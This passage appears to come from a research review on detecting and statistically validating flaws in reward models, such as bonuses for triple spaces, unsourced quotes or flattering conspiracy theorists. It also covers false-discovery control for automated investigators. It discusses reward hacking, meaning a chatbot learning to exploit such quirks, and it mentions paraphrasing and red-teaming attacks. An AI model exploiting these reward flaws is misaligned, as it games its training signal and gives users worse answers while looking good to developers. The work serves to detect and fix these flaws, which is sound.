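| 1 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
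| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two guesses were wrong, since the reward model took points away for spelling mistakes and doubled words. An analyst who tested either hunch would probably have concluded that the model handled sloppy text properly and moved on. The search kept trying variations, most likely because the judge rated these attributes so poorly. Doubled words had a win rate at or near zero, the lowest possible. The next variation happened to be one that the reward model rewarded.

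According to a later check, none of the sampled answers contained triple spaces or four of the other 16 candidate attributes. A screen of those answers would have missed all five, but an editing model can add them to answers.

The researchers then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on seven and uncertain on two. It ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. Answers containing code or mathematics lost points, while conversational answers usually gained them. The average effect over the 20 topics was only +0.07 points, so someone who had guessed this flaw correctly but tested it on an even mixture of topics would have found almost nothing.

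A chatbot might not learn to exploit this flaw, because training can't reinforce triple spaces if the chatbot never writes them. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the biases they found may never appear in a trained chatbot for this reason, but argue that it is hard to predict which ones will.

### What the search can miss

To find out what their method overlooks, the researchers planted biases and checked whether the language model would propose them. They chose three attributes that a simple text search can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They then made two altered copies of an ordinary reward model's scores,

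$$r_1 = r + b\,A + \varepsilon_1, \qquad r_2 = r - b\,A + \varepsilon_2$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if not, $b$ is the size of the planted bias, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The first copy played the reward model and the second played the judge, so the planted attribute was a flaw by construction.

The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bias. Its success depended more on how common the attribute was. It succeeded most often when many answers had the attribute and many didn't, and less often when nearly all or nearly none had it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first round can propose only attributes present in at least some samples, and that later variations may be important for finding rarer flaws. They also think their search is unlikely to have missed anything obvious and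 pervasive.

That conclusion is reasonable for familiar attributes, but the test was small. Each condition had ten trials, so seven successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. The test also covered only the proposal step, not the selection and validation that follow. A language model could easily have read about all three planted attributes.

The value of the later rounds is also uncertain. The researchers compared three ways to spend the same 320 hypotheses: five rounds with four variations of each survivor, three rounds with eight, or a single round. They scored each run by adding up the reward effects of the attributes it found, with a discount for repetition:

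$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\big(1 - \text{similarity to the closest stronger finding}\big)$$

An attribute worth 0.9 points adds only 0.18 if it is 80% similar to a stronger one. Five rounds did best and one round did worst, but each setting was run only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced anything to compare. The triple-space flaw took four rounds to appear, so extra rounds can reveal flaws that a shorter search would miss, but this example doesn't show how often that happens.

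### Hypotheses that a computer can check

A language model still has to add or recognise an attribute described in words, such as "extra spacing between words", and the three editing models sometimes interpreted the same attribute differently. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having the language model write each hypothesis as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, code that checks whether a text has more than 300 words gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute.

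Their system was built to find misleading patterns in data for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads unlabeled examples in batches of about 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch. A second language model checks how each pattern's code behaves on those examples and sends it back if it doesn't match the description. After removing duplicates, the system splits the data in two. It searches the larger part for patterns associated with a label, holding the expected share of false findings to 5%, and then tests those patterns again in the smaller part. A pattern must be significant both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

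In one collection of online comments, a language model found more than a word count did. The ten single words most associated with toxic comments were all insults. The language model's patterns also included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Together, the patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, although the system had not seen those annotations. When the researchers edited such mentions out of comments, classifiers became much less likely to call the comments toxic, so the classifiers had learned to treat the mere mention of these groups as a sign of toxicity.

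Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery steps separately on each of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark of preferred and rejected answers.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Significant patterns | Example | Found more in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal of a request for personal information | Preferred answers | 161 |
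| Maths | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Preferred answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred answers | 3.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates passed | | |

Length and formatting came up again. Nobody had named them as suspects in this data, but the instructions to GPT-4o listed text length, sentence count and punctuation as examples of patterns to look for, so their return is weaker evidence of independent discovery. In the Focus part, long answers with many bullet points tended to be rejected, whereas the usual suspicion is that such answers are favoured.

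The analysis didn't use a reward model, so the patterns describe only the benchmark. Some could still mislead a developer, because a reward model that only penalised length would score well on Focus. Others are harmless. Refusing to reveal personal information is presumably the right answer, and the Harry Potter pattern probably comes from a question or two about the books.

The earlier experiments show why checking a model matters. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the system selected ten patterns in the data. Editing out the pattern changed the predictions of BERT, an older language model, in nine of the ten cases, but changed the predictions of its successor, RoBERTa, in only six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no confirmed effect on either model, though that test had only 27 edited examples. On film reviews, words such as "excellent" and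 "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels, yet none of the 13 patterns tested passed the check. Sentiment words are part of that task, and the edits had to keep each review's meaning, so they left the predictions almost unchanged.

Code also limits what the system can express. A rule that detects triple spaces would be easy to write, but rules for flattery, invented facts or a condescending tone would not. On precise instruction following, 95 candidates failed, and Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the data contain no superficial patterns or only patterns that their rules can't capture.

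### Principles behind choices, and single failures

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to put preferences into words, but its goal is a short list of rules that a person can read and another model can follow. The method starts from pairs of answers with a recorded choice. A language model suggests principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the answer that is more concise". The method then merges similar principles, has a language model apply each one to the pairs, and keeps the few that best reproduce the recorded choices.

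An investigator could apply the method to a reward model's own choices to get a summary of what the model favours. But the method keeps principles that explain many choices, so it would drop a strong but rare flaw. It also checks how well each principle agrees with existing choices, without editing any answers, so it can't tell whether the model favours length or the detail that usually comes with it.

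Other researchers look for single answers that a reward model scores wrongly. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to guide this search, aiming to make the model more robust. The paraphrasing attack described earlier is the same kind of search.

A failing example is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody can describe the cause. Developers can add it to the training data with the correct label, but they can't tell from it how far the problem extends. If an answer's score drops by two points after rewording, the cause could be a missing word, a change in rhythm or the final punctuation, and the same change might not affect the next answer's score. Wang and colleagues say that the examples found in earlier work do not easily translate into descriptions of general biases. Developers can use a description such as "quotes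 a named official without a source" to predict how the reward model will score answers that nobody has tested yet, so the description can also turn out to be wrong.

The two kinds of search could inform each other. A language model could read a few hundred failing examples and propose what they have in common. Researchers would then test its proposals by editing new answers. This would also deal with part of the sampling problem, because the failing examples would contain oddities that ordinary answers lack.

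### Do the proposals repeat the known list?

Language models are trained on text that includes research on reward models. If they propose length, flattery and confidence because those are well-known problems, they add more hunches but cover much the same ground. Because of this risk, Wang and colleagues hid the purpose of the task from their proposer.

The results of *RewardExplainer* give some reason for concern. In this method, a language model reads two answers with different scores and proposes three properties that might explain the gap. Another model adds each property to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the property raises the score and removing it lowers the score. If edits moved scores up or down at random, at most about a quarter of proposals would pass.

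| Source of the proposals | Share passing both tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of attributes | 19% to 23% |
| GPT-4o, writing its own | 35% to 38% |
| A smaller model trained on the reward model's reactions | 38% to 48% |

The ranges cover three reward models, with 300 pairs of answers for each. Letting GPT-4o write its own proposals clearly helped, though partly because the fixed list has broad entries such as clarity, while its own can refer to a detail of the two answers. Training on the reward model's reactions helped further. The researchers had the smaller model make several proposals per pair, tested them all, and trained it to prefer the ones that passed.

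However, a method can explain a particular pair well without finding an unfamiliar flaw. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the method produced six candidate flaws: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, covering more than the question asked, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Most are close to the length and confidence problems that Fein and colleagues tested by hand. The training may have encouraged this, since GPT-4o wrote the explanations that the smaller model first learned from. To cover more examples of reward hacking, the researchers also added two datasets, one of which Bharadwaj and colleagues built around their own five attributes.

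The six candidate properties were already familiar, but they were still useful for repairing the reward model. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to include these properties and trained the model to keep rejecting those answers. Its accuracy on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

The search of Skywork-V2-8B found attributes less like the flaws analysts already list. About half of the ten confirmed attributes still resemble known flaws. Praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance is a form of sycophancy, unsourced quotations and claims of continuous learning are forms of invention, and bracketed explanations resemble the jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Triple spaces, the opening claim of objectivity and the additions to refusals are harder to match to any known flaw. Even the familiar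 attributes are specific enough for a developer to know what to fix.

Shuffling the scores before showing them to a proposer could measure how much it relies on what it has already read. Proposals that stayed the same would not depend on the reward model. In the test with planted biases, which came close to this, the language model kept suggesting openings such as "Sure" when the scores contained very little sign of them. It may have noticed that the answers differed in this way, or it may have known that such openings are a common complaint. In either case, the scores contributed little to the guess, and the later tests had to separate good proposals from bad ones.

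The scores did matter for the triple spaces, because only the reward model's response to extra spacing distinguished that guess from the failed ones before it. The guess started from an accident in one sampled answer. More capable proposers should help, as Wang and colleagues expect, but more varied samples may help as much. An investigator could deliberately include answers with typos, strange layouts, mixed languages or broken sentences to prompt guesses that aren't already in the literature.

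## How many false alarms does each approach raise, and how can they be held down?

The share of reported findings that are false depends on the test's threshold, how many of the tested attributes affect the score, and how often the test detects the ones that do. At a threshold of 0.05, an attribute with no effect passes one time in twenty, but the share of findings that are false can be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

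### What proportion of significant results is true

Let π be the proportion of tested attributes that really affect the score, P the power of the test and α the threshold. Real effects that pass the test make up a proportion πP of all tests, and false positives make up (1−π)α. The proportion of significant results that are true is therefore

$$\frac{\pi P}{\pi P + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

This is another form of the odds formula from genetics. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used the odds version to argue that false claims outnumber true ones in much of medical research.

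If 30% of an analyst's hunches are right and the test has 80% power, then 1,000 tests will cover 300 attributes that have an effect, and 240 of those will pass. Of the 700 with no effect, 35 (5%) will pass. So 240 of the 275 findings, or 87%, will be true.

Now suppose that only 1% of the hunches are right and the power is 20%, which is closer to the situation of candidate-gene researchers. Of 1,000 attributes tested, ten have an effect and two of those pass, along with about 50 that have no effect. Only 4% of the findings are true, although the threshold is the same.

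Better hunches can make up for a weak test. In an example from *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, the power is only 30%. When 10% of the hypotheses are true, 40% of the positive results are correct. When 40% of the hypotheses are true, the figure rises to 80%.

Nobody has measured π, the share of hunches that are true, for analysts' hunches about reward models. Wang and colleagues provide a crude guide. They tested seven well-known formatting habits, and only one raised the score on a broad mixture of prompts. If one in seven were typical, about 73% of the findings from a test with 80% power would be true. But seven habits and one reward model are too few to establish π.

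A broad screen starts with a much smaller π, the share of tested candidates that are real effects. Suppose an SAE has 32,000 features and 60 of them drive the reward. At a significance threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the screen finds 48 of the 60 but also flags about 1,597 of the other 31,940. Only 48 of its 1,645 hits, or about 3%, are real.

Ioannidis considered a similar case, in which 30 of 30,000 genes matter, and concluded that any single claim from such research is very unlikely to be true. But he used a significance threshold of 0.05. Genome-wide studies later avoided the problem by using a far stricter threshold.

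### Making a screen stricter

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for 32,000 tests to 0.05/32,000, or about 1.6×10⁻⁶. The expected number of false alarms falls from 1,597 to 0.05. If the power falls to 0.4, the screen finds 24 of the 60 drivers.

The power of 0.4 is an assumption. If each driver's effect is just large enough to give 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, the same data give only about 2% power at the stricter threshold, and the screen would find one or two drivers. Reaching 40% power takes about 2.6 times as many answers, which an investigator can usually generate.

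The correction is also stricter than many investigators need. It aims to avoid even one false positive, whereas someone looking for leads might accept a list in which one in twenty is false. The expected proportion of false findings on such a list is the false discovery rate (FDR), which is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Bon-EV* describes the procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*m*, the second with 2α/*m*, and so on. The investigator then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and reports it and all those before it.

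Here are ten made-up p-values, with a target of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure reports the first five, including the third, even though it missed its own threshold. Bonferroni would keep only the first two, and an uncorrected test would keep six.

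The thresholds are based on how many false alarms to expect by chance. If none of the ten attributes had an effect, an average of 0.25 of them would still pass a cut-off of 0.025. That is 5% of the five that did pass.

The table below shows the results of applying both corrections to the SAE screen. The last two rows assume equal effects for all 60 drivers and 2.6 times as much data as the first row.

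| Screen of 32,000 features | Real drivers found | False alarms | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48 | 1,597 | 3% |
| Bonferroni | 24 | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 43 | 2 | 95% |

Accepting two false alarms nearly doubles the number of real drivers found. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends this kind of control for genetics and brain imaging, where researchers pick candidates from a large set and then test them more rigorously.

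According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the procedure's guarantee covers p-values that are independent or positively correlated. It may not hold for SAE features, which can be related in other ways. For example, one may be active only when another is not. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any kind of dependence, but with 32,000 tests it makes every threshold about 11 times stricter.

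A second weakness matters more in a search for flaws. Most drivers are harmless, and setting them aside can leave a list with a much higher share of false alarms. Suppose a screen flags 100 drivers, of which 90 are real and ten are false alarms. Most of the real ones concern things like staying on topic. An investigator sets those aside and keeps 15 that look as if they shouldn't affect the score. A feature with no real connection to the score is quite likely to fit that description, so the 15 might include seven of the ten false alarms. The share of false alarms would then have risen from 10% of the drivers to 47% of the supposed flaws, so the investigator needs to test those 15 again on new answers.

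Retesting removes false alarms quickly, because each one has to pass the threshold by chance again. If an investigator retested the 1,645 uncorrected hits on new answers at the same threshold and power, about 38 real drivers and 80 false alarms would remain. A second retest would leave 31 real drivers and four false alarms.

Weitkunat, Kaelin and colleagues (2010), then employed by the tobacco company Philip Morris, worked out the general rule in *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies*. When a finding must pass *k* tests, α and P in the formula become α^*k* and P^*k*. They argue that adding studies improves the proportion of true findings more efficiently than enlarging them. In one of their examples, 80% of findings are true with either two studies of 860 people or four studies of 140. But a real effect has a 66% chance of passing both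 large studies and only a 0.16% chance of passing all four small ones, so the small studies would produce almost no findings.

### Counting false alarms with fake features

Investigators can also estimate the number of false alarms by adding fake features to the screen. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried this with a small language model and film reviews labeled positive or negative, keeping the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features.

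For each of these, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", a random imitation that correlates with the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the labels. A regression then used all 1,024 to predict the labels. A feature with no real link to the labels should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins, so the number of features that lose by a given margin estimates how many useless ones have won by that margin.

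With a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%, 129 of the 512 features beat their knockoffs by enough to be selected. This implies that at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by that margin or more. The FDR guarantee is approximate here because Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if feature activity followed a normal distribution.

A feature with a weak link to the labels could also fail, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which uses decoys similarly to check reported failures of language models, is more careful and separates "non-confirmation from absence". Keeping only the most active features would also be a poor way to search for flaws, because it discards rare features.

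### Tests that nobody counted

An analyst who reports one test of one hunch may still need to correct for multiple testing, because they may have run other tests along the way. If *n* independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*n*. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives this chance as 14% for three tests, 40% for ten and 54% for fifteen.

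Discarded hunches are the most obvious tests that go uncounted. An analyst who tries fifteen attributes and reports only the one that worked has run a small screen without correcting for multiple comparisons. The same problem arises when fifteen analysts each try one attribute and only the analyst who succeeds publishes.

Rewording is harder to notice, because trying a new version after the first shows nothing feels like improving the experiment. A test of flattery might add praise for the question, praise for the user or agreement with the user's opinion. The analyst also chooses the editing model and the topic. Three wordings, two editing models and five topics make 30 possible tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%. The tests usually share some answers, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

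Some experiments involve several tests from the start. If an analyst varies both flattery and length, the standard analysis tests the effect of flattery, the effect of length, and whether one changes the effect of the other. An analyst who had no particular hypothesis and reports whatever is significant has a 14% chance of a false positive across these three tests.

Testing repeatedly as data comes in adds more false alarms. An analyst might score 100 pairs, find a p-value of 0.09, and score another 100 to see whether the effect becomes clear. Checking five times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. An analyst who continues indefinitely will eventually get a significant result even for an attribute with no effect.

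Ioannidis groups such practices with selective reporting and other biases, and represents them by *u*, the proportion of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as positive. With *u* at 0.1, the proportion of findings from the good hunches that are true falls from 87% to 71%, and with *u* at 0.3, it falls to 52%. A screen with a proper correction would then be more reliable than good hunches, because the investigator knows how many tests it ran.

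Analysts can fix this by recording every hunch, wording and look at the data, then correcting for all of them. Or they can explore freely, settle on one wording and one analysis, and run a single test on new prompts. Wang and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, trying 320 hypotheses per topic but correcting for only ten at the next stage. This was valid because the new prompts had played no part in choosing those ten. With 20 topics, each corrected separately at 5%, chance would produce at most one false reward effect on average across all the topics. Each candidate also had to pass the test with the judge.

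### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a measure of evidence that researchers can check repeatedly as data come in. It is the amount of money a bettor would have after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis, the claim that an attribute has no effect. The bets must be fair, so if the claim is true, the bettor's money stays the same on average. A large e-value is evidence against the claim because fair bets rarely produce large gains.

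*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains this with pairs of patients, and the method works the same way with pairs of answers. Suppose the claim is that adding praise to an answer is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Before each pair, the analyst bets 40% of the money that the version with praise will score higher. A win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. If the claim is true, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair.

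If praise wins eight of the first ten pairs, the dollar becomes

$$1.4^{8} \times 0.6^{2} \approx 5.3$$

If it also wins eight of the next ten, the total is about 28 dollars. If it had won five of the first ten, the analyst would have had 42 cents left.

If praise had no effect, the money would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however often the analyst checked. The analyst can therefore stop as soon as it does, or keep going if the result is unclear, without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

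In exchange for this freedom, e-values make the same result look much weaker. For 16 wins in 20 pairs, the e-value is 28, while an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.006, or about one in 170. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains the difference by comparing a p-value to a bet chosen with hindsight, which can exaggerate the evidence.

E-values are also easy to combine. An analyst can multiply them when each comes from new data, and *E-values* (2019) shows that they can be averaged when they come from the same data. For example, if three editing models each add praise to the same answers, the analyst could average the three e-values to test whether the praise has an effect with any of the models.

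### How often language-model investigators are wrong

E-values are useful when a language model runs the search, because it proposes hypotheses, looks at results and changes its plans many times. Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often language models running such searches report patterns that aren't there (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, 2026). They studied models that generate text and images, not reward models.

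The experiment had five tasks. In one, the investigator had to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In others, it looked for prompts that produce cats of a particular colour, or too many right-handed people. Each investigator could send the target model between 400 and 900 queries, depending on the task.

The researchers compared five ways of investigating. None used a statistical test to decide what to report.

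- **Self-report:** Ask the target model to describe its own behaviour.
- **Uniform probing:** Spread the queries evenly over a fixed list of categories.
- **Repeated sampling:** Try fewer categories but sample each query several times.
- **Adaptive red teaming:** Write unusual or adversarial queries, choosing each batch in light of the last.
- **Investigator agent:** Keep a log of every query and answer, and use it to choose new queries and write the conclusions.

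To check each reported pattern, Madras and colleagues ran about 100 new queries and calculated a p-value. A false pattern should give a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so they counted the p-values above 0.5 and doubled the count to estimate how many patterns were false. They summarise the false discovery rates as 0.4 to 0.95. In their task-by-task results, the rate averaged over all tasks runs from about 0.4 for the investigator agent to about 0.8 for self-report.

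Some of the false reports sounded sensible. One image model described itself as bad at completing symmetrical drawings with dense patterns or dark backgrounds. In the check, it succeeded 99 times out of 100.

Madras and colleagues then wrapped each method in a statistical test. The investigator uses half its queries to look for patterns and the other half to test the patterns it proposes. The wrapper converts each p-value into an e-value using $E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5.

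A procedure called eBH, the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, decides which patterns to report. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$\frac{k \times E_{(k)}}{K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the *k*th largest e-value and *K* is the maximum number of hypotheses, fixed in advance. With *K* at 30 and a target of 0.1, a single pattern would need an e-value of 300, but ten patterns could all pass with 30 each. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, eBH keeps its guarantee however the hypotheses are related. The experiments used a refined version that needs somewhat less evidence.

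| Method | FDR on text tasks, alone | With wrapper | FDR on image tasks, alone | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The wrapper brought the rates down to about the 0.1 target or below, except for self-report on images. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were worded too loosely for the check to test the same thing again. With the wrapper, the methods also lost 36% of their true discoveries on average, partly because the wrapper requires stronger evidence and partly because it leaves half as many queries for the search.

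These error rates depend on the check, which used the same models as the search. If a model misunderstood a hypothesis in the same way both times, the check would confirm the mistake.

### How DISCO recovers some of the lost discoveries

The wrapper is inefficient when an investigator tests fewer hypotheses than the maximum. If the maximum is 30 and the investigator tests only 12, a single pattern still needs an e-value of 300, whereas a count of 12 would require only 120. Using the actual count isn't safe, because the investigator could stop after a lucky early result, and the count would then be low just when a false pattern had a high e-value.

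Madras and colleagues designed a method called DISCO that can safely correct for the number of hypotheses actually tested. In each round, a language model picks an old hypothesis or writes a new one. In a separate call, the model writes new queries, the target answers them, and a test chosen in advance gives a p-value. DISCO converts this to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product for that hypothesis. When the queries run out, DISCO applies eBH with the number of hypotheses actually tested to select which ones to report.

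The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The researchers fix two limits in advance. Once a hypothesis reaches a certain e-value (50 in the experiments) or a certain number of rounds (three), nobody may test it again.
2. The model that picks the next hypothesis sees only a coarse grade of the evidence so far, such as weak, moderate or strong. It never sees the target's answers.
3. If a hypothesis is false, its p-values follow a known distribution.
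4. The target's answer depends only on the current query. This holds for a model that doesn't change or remember earlier queries.

The first two assumptions keep the number of hypotheses from depending too closely on a lucky result. Even then, the guarantee is not absolute, because the version used in the experiments also assumes that no false hypothesis reached the limit of 50. Madras and colleagues calculate that this should hold in about 97% of runs.

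The fairest comparison for DISCO is with a method that also chooses hypotheses round by round but must use the maximum count. DISCO made 7.1 verified discoveries per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks, while the other method made 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's estimated FDR averaged no more than 0.01 in either group. But on the symmetry task it made only about one verified discovery per run, no more than the other method. Madras and colleagues suggest that language models have weaker intuitions about such an unusual subject.

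Hiding the answers from the model that picks hypotheses didn't seem to reduce the number of verified discoveries. On text tasks, the average was 8.9 with the answers hidden and 5.3 in a variant that could see them, which also relied on a different bound. On image tasks, the two were almost equal.

A simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis whose e-value passes 10 without adjusting for the number of hypotheses, did surprisingly well. On the language and image models, its FDR was also about 0.01, and it made 7.9 verified discoveries on text tasks and 5.9 on image tasks. However, it exceeded the target FDR in a simulation where real patterns were rare. The formula for true findings suggests that the rule works better when a language model proposes sensible hypotheses because π is then high, while in the simulation it was low.

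Nobody has published a test of DISCO on a reward model, but the method should transfer. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the fourth assumption holds. An investigator could treat each counterfactual pair as a query and score many more than 900 of them, which would make up for some of the lost power.

### False alarms that no correction removes

All these methods account for chance, but a result can mislead even when it is too strong to be due to chance. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a language model with random weights, in which parts of the model's activity correlated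 with whether each of 300 film reviews was positive.

A correction for multiple tests should remove those weak correlations. But a classifier trained on the random model's activity could also predict the sentiment to some extent, since even a random network passes on some information about the words it reads. A correction won't remove that result, but comparing the finding with the same analysis of a randomized network will show that training had nothing to do with it. The study of unstable preferences used a similar control when it suppressed 200 random features.

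Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make trivial effects statistically significant. Switching off almost any active feature changes a reward model's score a little. With 100,000 answers and a standard deviation of one point, a test will often detect an average change of 0.01 points, which is too small to matter for most purposes. Investigators should set a minimum effect, perhaps 0.1 points, and test whether a feature's effect exceeds it.

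A finding may also hold only for the prompts tested. The bonus for triple spaces, for example, held for prompts about conspiracy theories but became a penalty for workplace emails. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search that controls the false discovery rate, but its results still depend on the set of prompts, and it can miss rare failures.

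## What should count as replicating a reward model flaw?

A retest supports only the claim it tests. Confirming that one reward model scores answers about politics higher when they contain triple spaces requires testing the same model on new political prompts. Showing that reward models in general favor extra spacing requires testing other reward models, and showing that chatbots will learn to add extra spaces requires training a chatbot on the scores. The table lists five kinds of retest, roughly from weakest to strongest.

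| What changes in the retest | What a success rules out | Why a real flaw might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | A lucky sample | Too few answers, or a different mix of topics |
| The model that rewrites the answers | A side effect of one model's edits | The new model interprets the attribute differently |
| The SAE | An accident of one SAE's training | The second SAE divides the concept differently |
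| The reward model | A quirk of one reward model | The flaw really is peculiar to the first one |
| A language model is trained on the scores | A flaw with no practical effect | The language model never writes such answers |

Replicating a result with new prompts and new rewriting models is enough to establish that one reward model has a flaw. A second SAE matters only when the claim is about an internal feature.

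### Why effects shrink on new prompts

The winner's curse arises because an investigator who keeps the largest effects from a search also tends to keep measurements that chance has inflated. Suppose that 100 attributes each add exactly 0.20 points to the score, that each measurement has a standard error of 0.10, and that the investigator keeps every attribute measured above 0.30. About 16 will pass, with an average measured effect of 0.35. On new prompts, their average falls to 0.20, and only two or three of the 16 pass 0.30 again. Anyone who treated 0.35 as the true effect would have expected about 11 to pass.

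All 16 effects are real, so the retest was too small and its threshold too strict. With four times as many answers and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, nearly all would pass.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured the problem in 100 genetics papers that had tried to replicate 1,652 loci. 1,498 should have replicated based on the effects first reported, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888, which accounts for most of the shortfall. In the 39 papers that kept to one continental ancestry and gave the sample size for each locus, the corrected prediction was 458 replications and the actual number was 457.

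Shrinkage is only a tendency. The bonus for triple spaces was larger in the final test by Wang and colleagues than during their search.

Dattani, Howard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* that a finding can be significant in one test and not in the next without the two results differing significantly. Researchers often mistake this pattern for a failure to replicate. If flattery adds 0.30 points in one test and 0.15 in the next, each with a standard error of 0.10, only the first result is significant. But the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.14, so it isn't significant either. A better report would give both estimates and test the difference.

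Two broad screens can also produce different lists without either being wrong. Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, imagined a trait with 20 equally important variants and a study with a 10% chance of detecting each one. The study has an 88% chance of finding at least one variant, but a second study of the same size will usually find different ones. If two teams screened a reward model with 20 flaws and had the same chance of detecting each flaw, each team would find two on average, and their lists would have an average of 0.2 flaws in common. Each team should therefore test the other's findings directly instead of comparing lists.

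A successful retest multiplies the odds that a finding is real by power/α, just as a first significant result does. A failed retest multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\alpha}$$

If a retest has 90% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, a success multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by 18, and a failure divides them by 9.5. One success and one failure together less than double the odds. At 20% power, a failure divides the odds by only about 1.2, so an underpowered retest that finds nothing provides almost no evidence against the flaw.

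### When the effect comes from a mix of topics

*Population Stratification in the Context of Diverse Epidemiologic Surveys Sans Genome-Wide Data* describes a classic case of stratification, in which a set of variants called Gm seemed to be linked to type 2 diabetes among Native Americans. Gm and diabetes both varied with how much European ancestry people had, which made them look related.

The same thing happens when an investigator compares unedited answers across topics. Suppose that lists have no effect on scores within either of two topics, but how-to guides average 3 points and 80% of them contain lists, while political answers average 1 point and 20% contain lists. If the sample has equal numbers of guides and political answers, answers with lists still average 2.6 points and answers without them 1.4. Counterfactual pairs avoid this error.

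The effect may also differ between topics, a problem that pairs don't solve. Dattani and colleagues call this effect modification and distinguish it from stratification. Their example is the HIV drug abacavir, which can cause a dangerous allergic reaction in people with a particular gene variant. In one trial, keeping carriers off the drug cut the rate of these reactions from 2.7% to zero. An average over all patients would describe neither carriers nor non-carriers well.

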